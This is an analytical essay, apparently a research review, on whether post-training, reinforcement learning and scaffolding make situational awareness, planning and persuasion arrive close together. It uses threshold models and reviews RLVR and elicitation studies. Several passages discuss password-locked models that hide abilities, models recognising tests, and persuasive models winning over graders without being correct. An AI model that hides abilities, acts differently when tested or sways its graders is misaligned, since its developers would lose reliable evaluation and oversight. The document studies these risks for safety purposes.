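# Whether post-training and scaffolding unlock several AI capabilities at once

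## What happens after pretraining, and why it matters what is unlocked together

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then adapt to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. The first and largest stage, pretraining, gives the model its broad knowledge. The later stages, called post-training, can change the model's abilities within months, as can the software that developers put around the finished model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and pretraining runs.

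As models grew through pretraining, some abilities appeared early and others late. But if a few months of post-training can bring out several abilities that a model already has in rough form, those abilities may appear close together. Three of them matter particularly for safety: a model's awareness of its own situation, its ability to plan, and its ability to persuade people.

### How developers build and run a current model

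In pretraining, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections inside the network) so that it better predicts what comes next. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces the base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, the model needs the procedure for long multiplication. Likewise, continuing a story in which one colleague quietly undermines another requires some representation of what both of them want and believe. A base model has therefore already learned a good deal that is useful for reasoning about plans and people, although nothing in its training directs it to apply this to a user's request.

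Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training, in which the model continues to learn text prediction on selected data. The term has no agreed definition; *OctoThinker* (2025) says it reportedly came from an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes a stage that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training, and that mixes code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text into the general data. During this stage the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of examples moves the weights, drops to nearly zero. *ReMiT* (2026) describes this as a natural window for strengthening reasoning before post-training begins. Mid-training makes it harder to compare a "base" model with its successor, because it may already have produced part of what looks like an effect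 of post-training.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This is usually called instruction tuning when the examples pair requests with good replies, and it is also where the model starts to play a helpful character by default (the Assistant persona). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a single fine-tuning stage that covers mathematics, coding, science, tool use, software engineering, long dialogues, creative writing, role-play and safety. One round of training can therefore improve many skills at once because developers put all of them into the data, even if the skills share no deeper cause.

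Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces its own answers and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or running tests on a program. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are made by training with automatic checks or by imitating another model's chains of thought. Agentic reinforcement learning extends the method to multi-step tasks that involve tools.

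In practice, developers alternate between imitation training and reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model that made reasoning training widely known. The recipe starts with imitation of a small set of curated reasoning examples, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, then imitation of the resulting model's best outputs, then more reinforcement learning. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models in much the same sequence. Researchers cannot tell from the finished model alone which stage gave it a particular ability.

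Developers can still change a lot after training ends, for example by increasing inference-time compute, the computation a system does when someone uses it. More of it allows longer reasoning or more attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning answers "sugar cube", while a reasoning system considers and rejects a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean.

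A scaffold, or harness, is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which it can act, read the result and continue. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts the available improvements into tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among many candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The one-time cost was typically below 1% of the original training cost, though some methods made each use a hundred times more expensive. Those figures predate reasoning models, which need more computation in both training and use.

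### Latent capabilities and elicitation

A capability is latent when the model's weights already support it but ordinary prompting does not reliably show it. Elicitation is any method that brings it out without new pretraining. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI requires signatories to test their models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for instance by adapting scaffolds, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and inference-time compute.

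*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across typical inputs for the task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the prompt then supplies the skill. "Latent" is slightly broader than "possessed" because it also includes abilities that need a little fine-tuning to appear.

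A sudden improvement can have three quite different histories.

An ability that appears after pretraining may have been present but unused. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately created this situation by training models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. For tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often restored most of the performance, while a multiple-choice test took a few hundred. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on one locked skill also restored others, including some locked with a different password. This is a suggestive laboratory example of joint unlocking, but the researchers had created every lock themselves with the same kind of training, so it doesn't show whether naturally latent abilities share a common obstacle.

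A model may already have an ability before post-training but use it unreliably. Researchers look for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty. Training that makes the model succeed on the first try will seem like a large improvement to a user who asks once, but a small one to someone who was already sampling fifty answers.

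In the remaining case, the model learned something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that test scores before training cannot distinguish this case from the other two, because a latent ability and an absent one can both start from the same score. They propose measuring how much information training stores in the model. They take the model's prediction error in bits on each new training example just before the model learns from it, subtract the fully trained model's average error on fresh examples, and add up the differences.

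Suppose a model trains on a thousand yes/no questions, starting with guesses at an error of 1 bit per question and ending at 0.1 bits. If the error drops to 0.1 after ten examples, the total error above that final level is 9 bits. If it falls steadily over all thousand, the total is about 450 bits. The starting and final scores are the same in both cases, but the fast drop is what one expects when training uncovers an ability the model already has, and the slow one when training has to teach it. The measure also depends on the training procedure, and the error can drop quickly early on because the model is learning the expected answer format.

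An ability that a model already has but doesn't use can appear within days of somebody finding the right method, and several could appear together if one method unlocks them all. The timing of newly learned abilities depends much more on developers' priorities, because developers choose which training tasks to build.

### Situational awareness, planning and persuasion

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines all three side by side. The paper is an early proposal for testing models for dangerous capabilities, written by researchers at several AI companies, universities and research centres.

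Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its use of that knowledge. It includes knowing which company trained the model and being able to tell training, testing and real use apart. For example, a researcher can show the model a mix of transcripts from tests and from ordinary users, and ask which are which.

Long-horizon planning, as Shevlane and colleagues use the term, means making plans with many interdependent steps, adapting them when something goes wrong, and doing this in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error. To test it, an evaluator could ask an agent to book a trip through four cities on a fixed budget, then cancel one of its trains halfway through. The agent would have to make a sensible itinerary at the start, then notice which later bookings have become useless and replace them with the remaining money.

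Persuasion is the ability to shape what people believe or get them to do things they otherwise would not. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. British adults rated their agreement with political statements, talked with a model instructed to argue for a given side, and rated the statements again. The effect is the difference in average opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation. The effects of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, believed to differ only in post-training, differed by 3.5 percentage points. The team's fitted curve predicted a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. So post-training can change how persuasive a model is. The researchers did not measure whether the same update also changed planning or situational awareness.

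Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, though they noted that a human user can sometimes supply a missing one.

### Why the timing matters

Alignment is the work of making a model pursue what its developers intend. Developers can test and repair an alignment method against one new ability at a time only if the abilities arrive separately. If a method relies on human graders to reward good answers and the model's persuasive skill rises first, developers can look for answers that win graders over without being correct, and change the grading. If the model learns to recognise tests over the same months, the checks they would use for that repair become less trustworthy. Better planning adds misconduct spread over many steps, each harmless on its own. *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes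 a strong form of the general argument, that fast capability gains may break many of the assumptions behind alignment at about the same time. Its chief evidence is a single analogy with human beings, whose technology and culture broke the link between their behaviour and reproductive success in one quick burst. That is thin support for a forecast about language models, and the essay is mostly about superintelligence. The practical worry does not depend on the analogy, however. If a repair takes six months and new abilities arrive six weeks apart, developers will face several more abilities before they finish the repair for the first.

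### The claim and its two rivals

For each of the three capabilities, we can set a threshold and record the date when leading models first reach it. The central claim is that elicitation jumps, which are large and rapid rises in usable capability due to elicitation, bring these dates closer together than pretraining alone would have. We call this effect compression.

One rival view holds that the jumps are uneven. Training on mathematics and code might carry planning far forward and leave persuasion where it was, so that some gaps widen. According to the other rival, post-training may bring every date forward, but it leaves the order and the spacing as pretraining set them. With invented dates, in months from an arbitrary start, the three possibilities look like this:

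| | Situational awareness | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Compression: a jump in month 10 lifts both later abilities | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Uneven: a jump in month 10 lifts planning only | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| Order and spacing unchanged | 2 | 14 | 26 |

In the uneven case, the gap between planning and situational awareness shrinks from twelve months to four, while the gap between planning and persuasion grows from twelve months to twenty. The claim can therefore hold for one pair of abilities and fail for another, and an average over all three would hide this.

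Davidson and colleagues give an early reason to take unevenness seriously: the improvements they surveyed were often specific to one domain, whereas gains from more pretraining tended to be general. Two difficulties affect any test of the claim. The thresholds have no common unit, since one ability is a matter of correct classifications, another of completed tasks and the third of changed opinions, so moving a threshold can by itself create or remove a gap. And nobody can observe the dates that pretraining alone would have given, because developers post-train practically everything they release. Each kind of evidence gets around these difficulties only in part:

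- Theory can establish the conditions under which one jump carries several abilities past their thresholds, though not whether real models meet them.
- Controlled training experiments start from a known model and vary what follows, which helps to separate revealing an ability from building it.
- By altering the pretraining data, researchers can test whether pretraining decides what later training will unlock, and in which order.
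- Studies of agentic training environments show which skills a single kind of task rewards together.
- Comparing a base model with its own assistant-trained version isolates the effect of post-training as a whole, but not of any one stage.
- Repeated measurements during one training run give an actual sequence of changes, for that run.
- Games of strategy and deception call for planning and influence in the same task, under rules much simpler than ordinary life.
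- Trials with human participants measure persuasion on the people it is supposed to affect.
- When researchers change only the scaffold or the inference budget, the weights stay fixed, so newly trained skills cannot explain a gain.
- Estimates of compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement, put unlike gains on one scale and so expose unevenness.
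- Statistics across many models can show whether scores rise and fall together, but common growth in model size may produce the same pattern.
- The historical record supplies real dates, from a period in which developers changed many things between one release and the next.

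## Theory: when one jump closes the gaps and when it widens them

Whether a jump brings two capabilities closer together depends on how far leading models are from each threshold and how much of each distance the jump covers. A simple model lets us calculate the effect. It leaves out a great deal, but much of the disagreement over whether capabilities will arrive together is about which numbers to put into it.

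### A threshold model

Suppose each capability becomes usable once the computation used in a pretraining run passes a certain threshold. Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the numbers are so large that they are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. Without elicitation, a capability arrives when the largest pretraining run passes that capability's threshold.

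A jump enters the calculation through its compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues define this in four steps. They take a model's score on a task, then the score of an equally large model with the enhancement. Next they estimate how much training compute an unenhanced model would need to reach the higher score, and they divide that figure by the compute the model actually used. A gain of G therefore has the same effect as making pretraining G times larger, and a capability with its threshold at 10^θ FLOP becomes usable when

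log₁₀(pretraining compute) + log₁₀(G) ≥ θ

Researchers often call the product of gain and pretraining compute "effective compute", according to the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The gain can differ between capabilities, so one jump can give each capability a different effective compute.

The numbers in this example are invented. The largest training run uses 10^24.8 FLOP today, and this amount grows fivefold a year, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude. The thresholds are 10^25 FLOP for situational awareness, 10^25.5 for planning and 10^26.2 for persuasion. The table shows how many months until each capability arrives if a jump happens today.

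| Gains from the jump | Situational awareness | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| 30x for all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3x, 100x and 2x | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| None, 100x and 2x | 3 | 0 | 19 |

With no jump, the first and last arrivals are about 1.7 years apart. A 30x gain adds about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is enough for all three capabilities to arrive on the same day. In the third row, planning gets far more than it needs, while persuasion reaches an effective 10^25.1 FLOP and pretraining takes about 1.6 more years to cover the rest. In the last row, planning and situational awareness swap order, with planning arriving first.

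The low figure for persuasion is only meant to illustrate the effect of unevenness. The GPT-4o comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues would put the gain above 100x, because their fitted curve predicts only a small effect from a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

### Gaps in compute and gaps in time

A uniform gain doesn't change the gaps in compute between capabilities. The threshold for persuasion is 1.2 orders of magnitude above the one for situational awareness both before and after the jump. But all the capabilities that the jump puts within reach arrive on the same day, even if pretraining alone would have brought them months apart. In the example, a uniform gain must be about 25x to bring all three at once. With a gain of 10x, the first two arrive together and persuasion follows seven months later.

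The date of the jump matters too. If the 30x gain had come when the largest run was at 10^23 FLOP, none of the three capabilities would have arrived that day. They would have followed after about 9, 18 and 30 months, each two years earlier than without the jump but with the same spacing. So a single jump can compress the gaps or leave them unchanged, depending on how close the largest run is to the thresholds when it happens. If its gains are uneven, it can also widen some gaps, as between planning and persuasion in the third row.

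Faster growth in pretraining also shortens the gaps in time. At tenfold growth a year, the 1.2 orders of magnitude between the first and last thresholds would take 1.2 years instead of 1.7, without any elicitation. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an essay about how long one AI project can stay ahead of its rivals, describes a similar effect with two cars that get nearly all their acceleration from a strong wind blowing on both. The leader's advantage grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time. So abilities arriving in quick succession are weak evidence for elicitation jumps unless we also know how fast pretraining was growing.

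### Where the model is too simple

Planning may come close to having a sharp threshold. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 8% of its tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes about 60%. A small, smooth improvement in per-step reliability can therefore look like the sudden arrival of the ability to plan. Persuasion, measured as an average change in opinion, has no such threshold, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Moving that cut-off by half an order of magnitude moves the date in the example by more than eight months. A gap of a few months between planning and persuasion therefore means little unless it also appears with other reasonable cut-offs.

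Some tasks may have no threshold in pretraining compute. A bare language model cannot run code or browse the web, however large it is. Davidson and colleagues warn that the compute-equivalent gain stops being meaningful in such cases. When a scaffold makes such a task possible, we cannot say how many years of pretraining it saved.

**Independent capabilities.** The model treats each ability separately, but one may depend on another. Changing someone's mind over several weeks takes planning as well as good arguments. If a language model already argues well enough, a jump in planning alone could make it capable of long-running persuasion on the same day, even though the training didn't cover persuasion. Situational awareness could have a similar effect, because a system that understands how its training and deployment work can use that knowledge in its plans. A narrow gain can therefore unlock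 several abilities at once if it supplies the one thing they all lacked. Dependence can also cause delay. In the third row of the table, a harmful project that needs both planning and persuasion has to wait 19 months for persuasion.

Developers may find a large gain from one base model in stages rather than in a single release. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measured versions of GPT-4 that shared one base model. According to the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the base model scored 5% on METR's agentic tasks and the post-trained release scored 20%. Later post-training, tools and scaffolding raised the score to nearly 40%.

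In the invented example, suppose the uniform 30x gain accumulates at a steady rate over two years. Situational awareness then arrives after about two months, planning after six and persuasion after twelve. The gap between the first and last roughly halves, to about ten months.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that enhancements for the same task have diminishing returns, so that together they give much less than the product of their separate gains. Two methods that each give 6x would multiply to 36x, enough to carry all three capabilities over their thresholds. If they give only 15x together, persuasion comes four months late. Some methods, such as taking a majority vote among many answers, may also be one-time improvements, while training with tools leaves more room for progress.

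**Gains that do not depend on scale.** Larger models often benefit more from an enhancement. Davidson and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work step by step. Epoch AI describes the same pattern in pretraining, from experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew from 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10^16. These were very small training runs that compared network designs, so the figures do not carry over to post-training.

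Suppose a technique's gain is 10x today and doubles whenever pretraining compute grows fivefold. If pretraining compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and two thresholds that used to lie a year apart lie about eight months apart. The gap in pretraining compute between them also shrinks. A technique can also become important years after its invention, once models are large enough to benefit from it.

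### Why abilities might arrive together

Nate Soares makes the most ambitious argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some AI system will eventually start to work well far outside the situations it trained on, and will master fields as different as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He expects it because he thinks many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. He compares good capabilities to an attractor well, a region that a system slides into from many starting points.

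In the threshold model, this claim means that the largest gains will be broad and nearly uniform. They could still be gradual. An ability to generalise across fields, for example, could improve over ten years and lift every field together. A broad gain also might not make every ability usable at once, since some thresholds may be much further away than others.

A commenter on Soares's essay makes this point with an analogy from physics. Matter and energy are equivalent at a deep level, but because of the constants involved, producing even a human-sized pile of matter takes far more energy than people can generate. Someone before the industrial revolution might have wrongly concluded from the equivalence that a civilisation with huge amounts of energy would soon create huge amounts of matter. Likewise, scientific reasoning and the coherent pursuit of goals may rest on the same structure and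 still arrive many years apart. This seems to me the most damaging objection about timing, because it applies even if the two abilities share a structure.

Soares's main example has a similar weakness. He points out that one new species, humans, sharply outperforms other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Those advances came together on an evolutionary timescale, but ships carried more cargo than any animal could thousands of years before an aircraft flew faster than a falcon. The historical timescale is the relevant one for developers who need time to test and repair their methods.

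Soares adds that when capabilities generalise, alignment will fail to generalise with them. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. Several capabilities could arrive together whichever side is right about alignment.

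Aschenbrenner's argument is closer to current systems. His term "unhobbling" covers both elicitation and adding tools, and one of his main examples is giving a model more time to think. In 2024 he estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text), equivalent to a few minutes of human work, and that millions of tokens would be equivalent to several months. He thought a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach the missing skills, such as correcting errors, making plans and searching through possible solutions.

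If those few skills limit performance almost everywhere, teaching them once could unlock many abilities. The gain could also be large. Aschenbrenner cites experiments with the board game Hex in which about 1.2 extra orders of magnitude of thinking time replaced one order of magnitude of training. He estimates that if a similar relationship held for language models, four orders of magnitude more thinking would be equivalent to about three orders of magnitude more pretraining, or 1,000x.

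However, Hex is a single game with clear rules, and the missing skills on Aschenbrenner's list are mostly planning skills. It is much less clear that longer thinking helps a model nearly as much to recognise a test or persuade a sceptical voter. A 1,000x gain in planning with a small gain in persuasion would be a more extreme version of the table's third row. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unhobbling may not go as far as he expects and may leave us with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers.

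### Why they might arrive apart

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the best-known defender of gradual progress, argues that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, and that the worse version is already worth having. Applied to elicitation, his argument suggests that competing developers will take easy gains as they appear, so a thirtyfold improvement will rarely go unused for long. Each step would then push at most one or two capabilities past their thresholds.

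The obvious counterexample is the rapid rise of humans after their split from chimpanzees. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build useful technology, so that ability could increase quickly as a by-product, whereas AI developers work on usefulness directly. Richard Ngo criticises this answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but he calls the arguments on both sides speculative and says that writing the critique moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast change.

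If progress is smooth where people optimise and can be abrupt where they don't, as Christiano's answer suggests, then the prediction differs between our three capabilities. Developers compete hard on software engineering and other long tasks, so planning should improve in fairly small steps. Few of them try to make a model better at noticing that it is being tested, so situational awareness could jump as a side effect of training aimed at something else. Christiano's argument for gradual progress doesn't rule out such a jump.

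Gradual progress can also be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a commentary on a forecast by Tom Davidson, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Davidson forecasts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. In the invented example with a gain spread over two years, the capabilities arrive about four and then six months apart. A developer whose repairs take six months would have little or no time to spare between them, even without a sudden jump.

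Teaching a model to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic, and training a second model to check mathematical solutions helps only with mathematics. Davidson and colleagues contrast these narrow improvements with agent scaffolds, which improve planning, autonomy and error correction across many domains. They also note that a narrow method often has an equivalent in other domains. For example, a developer can train a checker for biological experiments as well as for mathematics. Several narrow improvements could therefore arrive in the same month because one company decided to build them all, but they would keep arriving together only as long as developers kept choosing to train those skills together.

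## Controlled training experiments: does reinforcement learning reveal ability or build it?

How close together abilities can arrive depends partly on whether training reveals them or has to build them. Researchers have studied this mostly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to make reasoning models. RLVR requires answers that a program can check, so nearly all of the experiments use mathematics, code or artificial puzzles.

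### How the training works

In each round of RLVR, the model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight. A program scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

A popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each answer relative to the others in its group:

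advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then raises the probability of everything in the correct answers, including mistaken steps that didn't affect the result.

If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time gets at least one correct answer in about 15% of its groups of eight, while a model that solves it 0.01% of the time does so in only about one group in 1,250. RLVR therefore depends on the model already succeeding sometimes, which is the main reason to suspect that it reveals abilities more than it builds them.

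### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers use pass@k to estimate what a model could already do before training. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For each problem, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k of the n answers includes a correct one. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The benchmark score is the average of this chance over all problems.

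Suppose a base model solves each problem on 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves 60% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model does thirty times better than the base model. But the base model solves more problems from 46 attempts onwards, and it solves nearly all of them with 256 attempts.

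*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this pattern in real models. It compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions trained with RLVR. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The same trend appeared in programming and in geometry problems with pictures.

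In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to borderline problems, which the base model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach, and if that approach is wrong, the occasional successes disappear.

Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. These solutions were about as predictable as the base model's own typical solutions, which suggests that training had not introduced a new kind of reasoning, though this check used only two problems. The results were different for distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each had.

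Their comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms matters more for elicitation jumps. Each trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. If the base model's rare successes are genuine, a better training method could produce a large further improvement without new pretraining.

### When the right answer is luck

Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test for reasoning models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guesses at random 1,024 times has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, therefore gives base models too much credit, because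 these models often reach a correct answer through faulty or incomplete reasoning.

The team's alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an answer only if its chain of thought is also correct. It uses the same formula but replaces c with the number of answers that meet both conditions. If a model gives 1,024 answers, of which ten are correct and only one of those ten has a correct chain of thought, its pass@256 is about 94% and its CoT-Pass@256 is 25%.

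People cannot read hundreds of thousands of solutions, so Wen and colleagues had a small reasoning model judge each chain of thought several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they came out after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks the difference was small because the base model also soon found proper solutions, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

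Lucky guesses cannot explain all of the earlier results. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems in one benchmark and 5 of 6 in AIME 2024. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests. The opposing study by Wen and colleagues tested one main pair of models, only on mathematics, and used a judge that can make mistakes.

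Wen and colleagues' result counts against the claim that RLVR narrows what a model can reason about, but it is weaker evidence that RLVR creates new reasoning. They prove that GRPO will, on average, make sound reasoning more common if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's chains of reasoning are sound, and that sound chains give the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The average advantage is then about +1.5 for sound chains and −0.4 for unsound ones, even though the program checks only the answers. But the update works on chains the model has already written. The improvement also appeared within the first 20 steps of a repeated training run, as one would expect if the model nearly had the ability before.

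### Steering a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing ability inside the base model without changing its weights.

The researchers first recorded a reasoning model's internal activity as it worked through problems. They then used a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to sort the model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories by their role in the reasoning. Typical roles are checking an intermediate result, setting a subgoal and going back to try something else. For each category, the researchers found a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activity.

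They then ran the two models side by side and kept the next token wherever both predicted the same one. Where the predictions differed, they used the reasoning model's activity to identify which kind of step should come next, and the base model wrote the token with the matching vector added. This hybrid's score shows how much of the difference between the two models comes from when they take each kind of step.

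For reasoning models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap on average, with steering on only about 5–12% of tokens. For distilled models, it recovered about 11%. The table shows results for one 32-billion-parameter base model paired with two reasoning models. Its scores differ slightly between the pairs because the team measured each pair separately.

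| Training of the reasoning model | Benchmark | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

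Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method trains on. Reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own successful attempts, so it mostly uses kinds of reasoning the model already produces. Distillation trains a model to copy a teacher, which may reason in ways that are new to the student. The hybrid recovered more of the distilled gap with larger base models, perhaps because those models could already use more of the teacher's methods. The researchers acknowledge that low recovery could also mean they failed to find the right vectors.

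Choosing the category at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and using random vectors made the base model worse. So the hybrid needs the right kind of step at the right moment. But a trained model supplies that timing, and one could fairly call this a new ability, because knowing when to doubt a calculation is a large part of being good at mathematics.

In a smaller experiment, *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. It taught three versions of a small Qwen model an invented arithmetic with scrambled symbols. One version learned to work forwards from the starting number, one learned to work backwards from the result, and one learned to do either at random. Working forwards suits ordinary calculations, and working backwards suits problems with an unknown starting number.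 All three versions solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the version that knew both methods exceeded 95%, while the others levelled off at about 60% and 50%.

Training taught the first version which method to use for which problem, but it produced no new methods in any of the three. So the same reinforcement learning can improve one model a lot and another only a little, and their scores before training don't predict the difference.

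### Skills built from smaller ones

Gains at each step compound over a long calculation, as they do over a long plan. If a calculation has five independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% increases the chance of getting the whole calculation right from about 0.24% to 17%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that apparently new abilities can arise this way.

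Researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, such as combining two settings of a three-rotor machine. They then tested the models on problems with two to five operations, which the training had never included. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at a rate of at least one in eight. Their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

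Wang and colleagues treat 128 failed attempts as evidence that the base model lacked the ability. But a model with a true success rate of 0.24% has only a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 92% in 1,024. Some of the "new" abilities may therefore have already been present in the base model, but too rarely expressed to appear in 128 attempts. Even so, raising the success rate from 0.24% to 60% would make the model useful for tasks it had almost always failed.

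The same training made some single operations worse, particularly in the Llama and Gemma models, because the method maximises average reward and can weaken or delay one skill if that produces a larger gain in another.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, offer stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can build something new, because they knew everything their model had been trained on. They trained a small model from scratch on invented replacement rules. One rule might allow the model to replace "dff" with "b". Pretraining used random chains of single replacements. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

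The harder problems could not be solved one replacement at a time within 256 tokens, so the model had to find shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the pretrained model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

A program could classify every step in this system, which let the researchers see how the change happened. Reinforcement learning first made single replacements more reliable. From about training iteration 5,000, the model increasingly merged several valid replacements into one. For example, it turned "bae" directly into "a" instead of turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". By about iteration 12,500, merged steps were more common than single ones, and the model reused many of the merged steps across problems.

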